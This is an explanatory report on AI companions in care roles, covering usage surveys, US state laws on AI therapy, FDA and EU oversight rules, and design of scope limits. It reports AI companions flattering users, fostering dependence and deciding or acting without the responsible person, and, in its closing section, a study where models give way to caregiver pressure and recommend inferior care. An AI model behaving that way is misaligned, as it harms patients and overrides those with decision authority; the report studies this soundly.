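# Keeping human decision authority over AI companions in care roles

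## What AI companions do in care, and which decisions belong to people

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that keeps up a personal, supportive relationship with a user over many exchanges. Companies sell some of these systems, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends or partners. Many people form a similar relationship with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT after first using it for something else, such as homework. Children, patients, pupils and frail older people now talk to both kinds of companion, and usually someone else is already responsible for them, such as a parent, a therapist, a teacher or a daughter who looks after her father. A care role is a position of responsibility for another person's welfare. Most care roles bring some decision authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision about someone's care, together with responsibility for the result. The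 practical problem is how a companion can help people in care roles without taking over their decisions.

In care, AI companions are better defined by how people use them than by what they were designed for, because a parent faces the same problem whichever product the child confides in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only chatbots designed for emotional engagement, which would leave out ChatGPT, though it adds that people sometimes form relationships with other AI systems by accident during ordinary work. The products people confide in are mostly general ones. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), researchers at Elon University surveyed American adults who use chatbots for social or personal purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while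 8% had used Character.AI.

The psychologist Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, explains why general chatbots so easily become companions. Unlike older mental health programs, which followed a fixed protocol, a language model lets the user steer the conversation, can remember what came before, and answers at any hour. People also tend to treat computers as they treat other people, even when they know better, and they disclose more to them. In one experiment Grohol cites, participants reported more symptoms of depression and trauma to a computer interviewer than to a human one. People often use chatbots as both tools and companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with chatbots, and asked again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using them, the number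 who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217, while about 40% still described a tool or assistant.

### Who uses them

The polling company Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Most of those with an AI companion rated the relationship as middling.

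Younger children use chatbots too. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, commissioned by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. Of the children who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The 37% amounts to nearly a third of all children in the age range, close to Gallup's result for older teenagers. When asked whom they would go to first with a question about their health, 12% of all the children and 27% of daily AI users chose a chatbot over an adult. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to a separate survey described in Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The share was 58% in the March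 survey, so the exact number depends on the wording.

The Elon researchers counted 27% of adult American internet users as companion users, a generous count because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of these users, half talked through personal problems or feelings with AI, 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. Those who considered it a friend make up about 8% of adults online, which is probably closer to the group most readers would picture as companion users.

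### Loneliness and dependence

Evidence on whether companions relieve loneliness is mixed, and the results look worse in longer studies. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, 2024) found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But in a three-week randomised trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats with a companion did no more for loneliness or human relationships than daily word games, and the word games were more habit-forming. Over a year, Zhang and colleagues found that sustained, personal use of chatbots was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people face to face. The associations were small, though, and only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Unhappy people may also have withdrawn to their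 chatbots; Gallup likewise found companion users lonelier but could not say which came first. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence of cause, from an experiment paying 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation and increased contact in person, but had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the experiment is better evidence about everyday reliance than about companionship. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which at 700 million users would be about a million people. Milder reliance is common, and 42% of American children who use AI daily told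 Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard.

### What companions offer where care is short

This matters largely because therapists are hard to get. Grohol collects figures on the shortage. Half the world's countries have 13 or fewer mental health workers per 100,000 people. In a national study of American psychiatry practices, 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Federal projections for 2038 show the United States short of roughly 43,800 psychiatrists and nearly 99,800 psychologists, assuming that people who now go without care continue to do so.

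Purpose-built chatbots can do some good. Grohol describes a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. After two weeks, young adults who used it had fewer depressive symptoms than a comparison group given only information. Across studies, the improvements in depression and anxiety are small to moderate. Many of the comparison groups were weak and the follow-up was short, so the evidence is far from showing that a chatbot can replace therapy. The results also don't carry over to general chatbots, which have no defined scope and no clinician behind them.

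Schools have a similar shortage, since few can afford individual tutoring for every pupil who would benefit. In elder care, Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025) cites a lack of home care nurses and health assistants in most countries as a reason to use companions.

AI companions are also available outside working hours. A therapist sees a patient for perhaps one hour a week, and a teacher goes home in the afternoon. A teenager who cannot stop worrying at two in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to, because nobody else is there or because she is unwilling to wake anyone.

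### Where the authority in a care role comes from

As guardians, parents are legally responsible for a child's upbringing and can decide on the child's behalf, within limits that a court can enforce. They normally decide, for example, whether a ten-year-old starts counselling. An adult who can no longer decide alone may have a court-appointed guardian, or may have chosen someone in advance under a power of attorney. A family caregiver with neither appointment does much of the work and often knows the person best, but has no general legal power to overrule them. For example, an older man with a clear mind can refuse to move out of his house, however worried his daughter is.

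A clinician's authority rests on a licence, which a public body grants and can take away, and on a duty of care, the legal obligation to treat patients with reasonable skill. Grohol points out that a therapist's duty continues after the session ends and includes assessing risk over time, planning for the patient's safety, reporting when the law requires it, and getting more help when the patient needs it. Typical clinical decisions include making a diagnosis and judging whether a suicidal patient can safely go home. But a competent adult can decline treatment, and a guardian usually has to consent for a child. Some lawmakers have started to add rules on AI, as Illinois did when it limited the use of AI in therapy.

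Parents and the state entrust pupils to a school, which delegates part of that responsibility to teachers. Teachers decide, for example, what mark an essay has earned and whether a pupil is ready for the next topic. Companions make it harder to judge whether a pupil is ready. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, nearly two-thirds of them in ways that hand over the thinking. A teacher looking at a good essay may need to find out what the pupil can do without help.

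### Inform, recommend, decide, act

"Helping" a parent or a doctor can mean at least four things. Suppose a nine-year-old lies awake until eleven on most school nights, and she or her mother tells an AI companion about it.

An AI companion informs people when it gives them facts and leaves the choice to them. For example, it might explain that school-age children generally need nine to twelve hours of sleep, and that screens and worry can both delay sleep.

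Recommending means favouring one course of action and giving reasons for it. An AI companion might recommend taking the tablet out of the bedroom and putting the lights out at half past eight, then trying this for two weeks while keeping a diary.

Deciding means settling what will happen, and the decisions about one tired child belong to three adults. The mother may accept a bedtime of half past eight, or reject it because the girl's father gets home at eight and this is the only time they have together. If the girl snores and gasps in her sleep, a doctor has to decide whether to test for a breathing disorder and whether medicine makes sense. Her teacher can decide to give her a few extra days for a project.

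An AI companion acts when it changes something outside the conversation. One with access to a family's devices and accounts could lock the tablet at eight, book a doctor's appointment, email the school or order melatonin.

Acting is not always more intrusive than recommending. If the mother has set the rule about the tablet, a system that locks it at eight is carrying out her decision. If the system locks the tablet because its own analysis favours an earlier bedtime, it has made the decision itself, and she finds out when her daughter complains. The difference is whether a person with the authority to decide did so between the recommendation and the action.

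The boundary between recommending and deciding depends on who receives the advice. An adult can weigh "you should stay home tomorrow" against other considerations, but a nine-year-old who reads it alone at midnight may take the matter as settled. Information can also steer people, for example if a companion covers melatonin at length and leaves out the family doctor. A rule that lets companions inform and recommend but never decide is a sensible start, but careful wording alone is not enough to make it work with a child.

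### Why the decision should stay with a person

Accountability is the most durable argument for leaving care decisions to people, because it would still apply if AI models became more capable. If a doctor misses a serious illness, the patient can complain to the licensing body or sue, and the doctor may lose the right to practise. A chatbot cannot lose a licence or answer for its advice in court. Its maker may be liable for a faulty product, but the maker never took on the care of that patient.

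Parents and therapists can know things about a person that a companion doesn't. The mother knows about the father's late shift, and a therapist can see that a patient who claims to be fine has stopped washing. A companion works mainly from what the user tells it, and it tends to agree. Grohol contrasts this with therapy, where the clinician's job includes challenging a distorted belief and staying with the patient through the discomfort. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. But users may also tell a companion things they have told nobody else. Among the children in the March survey who had seen a chatbot produce something unsuitable for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult. Leaving the decision with a parent does little good if the parent is the last to hear of the problem, which is a reason to design companions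 so that the right information reaches the right adult.

People can also act outside a conversation. A parent can sit on the edge of the bed. A therapist can check whether a patient followed the safety plan and can call an ambulance; Grohol notes that general chatbots can do neither. This argument is weaker than it was, because developers can connect an AI system to a phone line or an alert service. Once they do, the argument depends on accountability again, because somebody still has to answer for the call that the system made or failed to make.

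### Where a person can step in

Designers can give people the final say in several ways, which differ in how much the AI does alone. The AI does least under approval before sending, where a person accepts, edits or replaces each message before the user sees it. Researchers have tried this in supervised tutoring. A teenager who writes at two in the morning therefore gets no reply unless a staff member is awake to review it.

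Under deferred review, the AI conducts the conversation by itself but shares its conclusions, such as a likely diagnosis or a treatment plan, only after a professional has authorised them. The mother could describe her daughter's nights to the system that evening and hear from the doctor the next day.

With monitoring, the AI companion replies directly to the child, and an adult reads the records or receives alerts. The child gets help immediately, at any hour, but the adult may not learn what the companion recommended until after the child has acted on it.

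## Which decisions the law reserves for licensed professionals

Some US states already prohibit therapists from using some of these designs. States license the mental health professions, and since 2025 nine states have passed laws on AI that acts as a clinician. Most of the nine reserve therapy for people with a licence, but they differ on whether a licensed therapist may let an AI companion talk to her client.

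### What Illinois lets a therapist delegate

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, sorts the work around therapy into three categories. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and drafting messages about practical matters such as appointment times. Supplementary support covers keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to follow clients' progress (which a professional has to review), and finding outside services for a client. Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress, which is much of what people want from a companion.

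A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary support if she takes full responsibility for everything the system produces. She may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

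A therapist's approval matters only for recommendations and plans. The bans on AI talking to clients and detecting emotions have no exception for supervised use. Read literally, the ban on detecting emotions would stop a therapist from using software that flags a client's messages as suicidal.

Another provision bars anyone, including technology companies, from offering or advertising therapy to the public in Illinois, through internet-based AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists, but not physicians. Read literally, the limits on AI therefore don't bind psychiatrists, but the ban on unlicensed therapy might. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that ban to cover them.

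A therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants AI to help with tasks such as the notes must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose. The client or a legal representative must then agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for any breach of the act, depending on the harm done.

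The act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help and educational material that is open to the public and does not claim to offer therapy. Only the self-help exception is much use to a software company. Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support must come from people who have experienced mental illness or addiction, which excludes a chatbot even if its persona includes a history of depression.

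### Three designs under the Illinois act

Illinois allows a therapist to use an AI system to draft a treatment plan from her notes if she reviews and approves the plan before using it. In this arrangement, the system never communicates with the client, and the therapist remains responsible for the result. If the system works from a recording of the session, she also needs the client's written consent.

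Now suppose she gives the same client an AI companion to talk to between sessions. It comforts him when he panics at night, and she reads every transcript the next morning. Illinois law prohibits a licensed therapist from doing this, however carefully she supervises the companion. Comforting a distressed client is therapeutic communication, and it is hard to argue that a companion she gives her own client is outside a professional setting. Watching the conversations live would not make this lawful, because the AI would still be interacting directly with the client.

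The act is less clear on whether a therapist may send AI-written messages after approving them. The law firm Orrick, in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), reads the act as allowing this when the professional has judged the message appropriate. That is plausible, since the therapist is then the one communicating. But the act doesn't expressly allow it, and it permits AI assistance only with tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, so a cautious therapist would want the regulator's view first.

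A self-help app that teaches breathing exercises and helps users keep a mood diary is allowed under an exception if it is available to anyone and its maker does not present it as therapy. The exception no longer applies if the maker advertises the app as an "AI therapist". The exception probably also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, although its terms "materials" and "resources" don't naturally describe a chatbot that replies to users.

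### How other states differ

Supervised AI companions are the most useful case for comparing the other laws, because the rules for them differ even among states that all claim to reserve therapy for humans.

| State | In force | May a therapist let an AI companion hold therapeutic conversations with a client? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Not addressed in the chatbot chapter; companies may offer mental health chatbots directly, with disclosure |
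| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | No |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | No |
| Delaware | Approved 23 April 2026 | Not addressed; the law covers medical and nursing licences and titles |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Apparently, if the professional reviews and approves the services |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Apparently, for an existing patient who consents |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Not addressed; the law covers advertising |
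| Maine | July 2026 | No |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Only with the therapist taking part in real time |

Published counts of these laws differ, in large part because some include laws that only regulate titles or disclosure. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight states, leaving out Colorado's therapy law. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) counts seven, including Colorado but not Utah or Delaware. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six.

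The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also prohibits them from offering a system "specifically programmed" for work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Each violation can bring a $15,000 penalty. The ban on offering such systems probably does not cover a general chatbot, even if some users treat it as a therapist, because it was not programmed specifically for therapy. Clinicians in Nevada, including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, and they must check the accuracy of AI-generated bills and notes themselves. Drafting a treatment plan does not fit easily among those tasks, so the plan-drafting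 system that Illinois permits is probably unlawful in Nevada.

Nevada's act also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A school could still buy an AI maths tutor, but not a chatbot that counsels anxious pupils in place of its counsellor. The legislature asked the state's education department for a policy on how school staff may use AI when they provide counselling. The Nevada Department of Education's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (2026), a memo to school superintendents, describes AI as permitted only for administrative tasks.

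Utah, by contrast, permits mental health chatbots. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a company may offer a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, as long as it discloses that the chatbot is AI. It must tell users this before they first use the chatbot, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising, and fines reach $2,500 per violation.

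Utah also gives companies a defence against claims under its professional licensing law. To qualify, a company must have put a detailed safety policy into practice and must keep documentation about the chatbot, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*. The policy has to describe how licensed professionals took part in developing the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Professionals therefore help develop the chatbot but take no part in individual users' conversations or in deciding what care those users need.

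Rhode Island used much of Illinois's wording, and Moen calls its law almost a word-for-word copy, but the clause on talking to clients is different. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) bars AI from therapeutic communication unless the professional has already agreed to treat the patient and the patient consents. The companion that comforts a client at night therefore appears to be lawful there. The therapist is responsible for her clinical judgement and for reasonable oversight of how the patient uses the system, but not for the vendor's algorithms or outputs, whereas an Illinois therapist is responsible for every output. AI still may not make independent therapeutic decisions or determine a treatment plan. The act took effect on passage, which Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare*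 (2026) dates to 22 June 2026. Becker's gives January 2027, but Nixon Peabody lists that date for a different Rhode Island law, on companions.

Vermont comes closest to defining the decision that must stay with a person. In the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a "therapeutic decision" is the final clinical determination about a diagnosis, or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. Companies may not offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or the services are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules, as long as they review and approve any mental health services. The act doesn't set a time for this review, so it might be enough for a therapist to read transcripts the next morning, or a regulator might insist on approval before each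 message. Vermont's AI advisory council must recommend further legislation by 15 January 2027, which may settle when the review has to happen.

Maine's law is closer to Illinois's. The governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 13 April. Orrick's tracker of state laws describes the same division between support and therapeutic communication and requirement for approval of treatment plans, and a similar consent rule for recorded sessions. It gives 14 July as the effective date, while Becker's gives 29 July. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) is unusual in letting AI take part in therapeutic communication only while the professional, the client and the AI are interacting in real time. A therapist could use a companion during a session, but could not give it to the client to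 use alone at home.

### Posing as a professional

Tennessee and Delaware regulate what an AI system may be called, but not what it says in conversation. According to LexBlog (2026), Tennessee forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to advertise it as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one, and lets private individuals sue. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026) prevents AI from holding a licence as a nurse, doctor or physician assistant, or using those titles. It does not mention therapists, psychologists or counsellors, so a chatbot could be called "Anna, your therapist" without breaking this law, but not "Dr. Anna".

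According to Tobey and colleagues, several of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots contain similar bans, alongside crisis protocols and, in most states, parental tools. Colorado's companion law extends the ban to dietitians and lawyers. Nebraska's prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026). Connecticut's goes beyond titles and, with narrow exceptions, bars a company from offering minors any companion it can reasonably foresee is capable of offering mental health services.

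States can also use their older licensing laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* describes the suit as the first known case of a state medical licensing authority using its professional practice law against an AI platform.

Bans on false professional titles are easy to justify, because a user who believes that a licensed psychiatrist is advising her will give the advice more weight. But these bans do little to prevent a companion that claims no title from telling a patient to stop taking his medicine.

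### Chatbots as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, while the states license clinicians. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, so the FDA generally does not regulate companions sold for friendship.

In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in this scenario had repeatedly refused to see a therapist but was willing to try software. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a health professional to examine the patient fully before prescribing the chatbot, partly because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. It also wanted the patient and professional to agree in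 advance on what to do if the symptoms got worse, and the prescriber to have access to information about the patient's chatbot use.

The committee agreed that an important early step was to create a shared scale for how much autonomy a device has and how much it can affect the patient, and discussed the levels used for self-driving cars as a model. The FDA's scenarios show why such a scale would help. The chatbot begins as a treatment that a doctor prescribes. The maker then sells it without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis, later lets it diagnose depression by itself, and finally has it diagnose and treat several conditions in people who have never seen a doctor about them. By the end, the software makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment that the doctor made at the start. The committee was more comfortable with devices treating mild symptoms than moderate or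 severe depression, and suggested that trials might need to show that an autonomous device does as well as one with human involvement. For children, it wanted devices built for each age group and special training for prescribers.

The FDA does not have to follow this advice. When the committee met, the agency had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, which may let selected manufacturers offer digital health devices, including some for behavioural health, to Medicare patients before the usual authorisation, while the manufacturers collect data on the results.

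In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, asking how it should assess risk, what evidence it should require before sale and how it should monitor devices afterwards. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that the idea of judging such devices by "competency" has led some legal experts to question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's duties, and to fear confusion among regulators. The worry makes sense, because state licensing boards assess people's competence, while the FDA usually asks whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, but it had not yet turned the paper into policy.

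The effect of FDA clearance would vary by state. Rhode Island exempts cleared AI tools from its act, and Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend them. Illinois's act has no such exception, so a therapist there could face a state ban on a chatbot that the FDA had found safe and effective.

### The European Union's oversight duty

EU member states, rather than the EU's AI Act, decide who may practise therapy. The Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), override or ignore its output, and stop it. A clinic, school or other organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it.

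A chatbot sold to treat depression would normally be high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. An AI system that grades pupils or uses their results to steer their learning would also normally be high-risk. A companion sold for friendship usually would not be, although its maker has to tell users that they are talking to AI. The oversight duty was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as grading and in August 2027 for medical devices. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

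The duty is less strict than Illinois's rule. Someone must be able to step in, but no professional has to approve each message or conduct the conversation, so a monitored therapy chatbot could comply.

### Do bans send people to unsupervised chatbots?

Critics of the American bans argue that they deprive patients of care. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment too early. Critics could also point to the shortage of therapists. A client in Illinois who panics at two in the morning cannot use a companion that his own therapist supervises, but he can open ChatGPT, where no clinician will read what he writes. The laws are also strictest on the purpose-built chatbots that have some trial evidence behind them.

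Supporters reply that a cheap chatbot is a poor substitute for care. In a Colorado House Democrats statement, state senator Judy Amabile pointed to lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots and said that lawmakers could not let chatbots replace certified providers. Mabrey, another backer of the law, called chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and noted that therapists can still use AI for administrative work. The Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* describes a similar aim of stopping chatbots such as ChatGPT from replacing live therapists. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Mental Health Care* (2026) adds concerns about bias, informed consent and confidentiality, though the group also sought amendments to that state's bill.

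Supporters of the bans have a good case against companies that would sell software in place of a therapist, but a weaker one against a therapist who wants to supervise a companion for her own client, since the client may well use a chatbot anyway. The best-known lawsuits over deaths concern general and companion chatbots, which the therapy laws mostly do not cover. It is hard to know yet whether the bans have moved patients to such chatbots, because the oldest ban is less than two years old.

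Rhode Island's act deals with part of the problem, but only when a client tells his therapist that he has been using an AI program on his own initiative. The therapist may then discuss it with him and offer guidance, and she is responsible for explaining its risks, monitoring his safety and intervening when necessary.

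## How a companion keeps within its role

A therapist who lets her client use a companion, or a parent who allows one at home, will not see most of the conversations. Both depend on the companion's scope limits, which are rules about what it may say, recommend or do. Developers can write sensible limits, but the models behind companions do not always follow them, especially when a user repeatedly pressures them to break the limits.

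### What the companion should do

A companion used in care should tell people that it is an AI at the start and whenever they ask. It should claim no credentials, and several states now ban such claims. It should not diagnose. For the nine-year-old who sleeps badly, it can tell her mother that snoring and gasping may be signs of a breathing disorder and that a doctor can test for one, but it should not say that the girl has it.

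A companion also should not overrule a treatment plan. Suppose a therapist has asked an anxious patient to practise taking the bus, and the patient wants permission to skip it. The companion can help him work out what went wrong last time and how to tell the therapist. Similarly, when a question is for a responsible adult to decide, the companion should refer it to that adult and help the user prepare for the conversation. A girl who asks whether she can quit counselling might need help explaining to her father what she dislikes about it.

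The companion should never discourage contact with other people, and it should let users leave without making them feel guilty. This protects human decision authority as well as friendships, because parents can't act on problems they never hear about.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, covers much of this. One rule bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, even if the user sees the model as a companion. The rule also tells the model not to make users' decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The acceptable reply leaves the choice with the user and asks when the feelings started to change, while the unacceptable reply is a confident yes.

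### How developers produce this behaviour

AI developers shape a model's behaviour partly by training it on examples and feedback, and written rules give them a target to train towards. OpenAI's rules also rank instructions by authority. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override the highest-ranking rules, which include the one on human relationships. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by the product developer's and then the user's.

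A companion's behaviour can differ from what its rules describe. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

Teenagers get additional rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, be transparent, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. ChatGPT should take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stricter rules for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates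 to be under 18. With these users, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. It also reminds them to take breaks and tells them again that they are using an AI. OpenAI has begun to publish results from tests of how its models behave with under-18s, but the areas it lists, such as self-harm and eating disorders, do not include emotional dependence.

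A developer can add limits through system instructions, which the model receives along with the conversation. In 2024 OpenAI gave the example of an algebra tutor whose instructions tell it to offer hints and never the full solution. If the pupil demands the answer, the developer's instruction takes precedence. A companion could similarly be instructed to send questions about doses to the clinic's nurses.

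Persona and memory settings can support these limits or undermine them. A persona called "Dr. Anna" makes a rule against claiming credentials nearly useless. Memory can help a companion bring up the therapist the user will see on Thursday, but a long shared history can also make it harder for the user to leave the companion.

Limits on tools are more reliable than instructions because they don't depend on the model following them. A companion that can read a patient's medication list but not change it cannot cancel a prescription, whatever the patient gets it to write. Developers can also add a guardrail, software that checks a companion's output against a scope limit and blocks or rewrites anything outside that limit. AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, uses a separate AI agent for this.

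### A question about stopping a medicine

Suppose a man has taken an antidepressant for four months. He tells his companion that he feels better but emotionally flat, and that his next appointment is five weeks away. He asks whether he can just stop taking the tablets.

The companion would overstep if it told him that he knows his own body and that four months is long enough, then suggested halving the dose this week and stopping next week. He might find this supportive because it is what he hoped to hear, but the companion would be setting a dosing schedule without knowing his history or why the doctor chose the drug.

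A better reply would tell him that some antidepressants can cause emotional flatness and that this is worth raising now instead of in five weeks. It would explain that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, poor sleep and anxiety, and that the depression may return, so he should talk to the prescriber before changing the dose. It would ask whether he has had any thoughts of harming himself, because if he has, he needs help the same day. If he hasn't, it could suggest phoning the practice or a pharmacist in the morning, and offer to draft a message saying what he takes, what has changed and what he wants to do.

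As a competent adult, he may still decide to stop taking the medicine. The better reply leaves that choice to him and leaves advice on doses and alternatives to the prescriber. Refusing to discuss the medicine at all would also be a failure, because he might then stop suddenly without knowing the risks.

### Giving way to caregivers

The person asking an AI companion for advice is often not the patient. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models keep giving appropriate advice when a caregiver wants something worse for the patient. They used clinical guidelines and reference works to create 450 cases, 150 each in eldercare, paediatrics and veterinary care. Each case had a recommended action and a clinically inferior alternative.

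One AI model played the caregiver, who was an adult child, parent or pet owner, and talked for up to five turns with the model under test, which was instructed to act as a doctor or vet. The caregiver expressed no preference in some conversations and repeatedly asked for the inferior option in others, but the medical facts stayed the same. Another AI model judged the replies and stopped at the first one that amounted to inappropriate care. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where a model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

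| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Became inappropriate within five turns, no preference stated | Became inappropriate within five turns, caregiver wanted the inferior option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
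| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the failures came after the first reply. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply and in 42.0% after one follow-up. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while stating its objections. When caregivers kept asking for the recommended care, failure rates were close to those when caregivers expressed no preference, so persistence alone does not explain the result. Depending on the model, the judge rated 78% to 91% of the failures under pressure as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

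The researchers also varied how the caregiver argued. An emotional or authoritative manner made little difference unless the caregiver also asked for the inferior option. When the caregiver did ask for it, citing practical obstacles increased failures the most in every model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 65.2% when the caregiver stressed that the recommended care was hard to manage.

The most worrying result for decision authority is that the models seldom tried to find out what an older patient wanted when his adult child asked for an inferior treatment. In 112 eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues compared requests for the inferior option from the patient and from the child. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be chance. The authority to choose a worse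 treatment normally lies with the patient, not his child. When the child made the request, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or recommended checking them, in 12.6% of the first inappropriate replies and 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

The table probably overstates the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations from eldercare and paediatrics. In the subset that allowed a direct comparison, pressure raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points in their ratings, compared with 46.7 points in the AI judge's. The simulated caregivers also never dropped their request, though many real ones would. And the models were playing doctors and vets, so the study can't show how often a companion would give way if it were instructed to leave clinical decisions to professionals.

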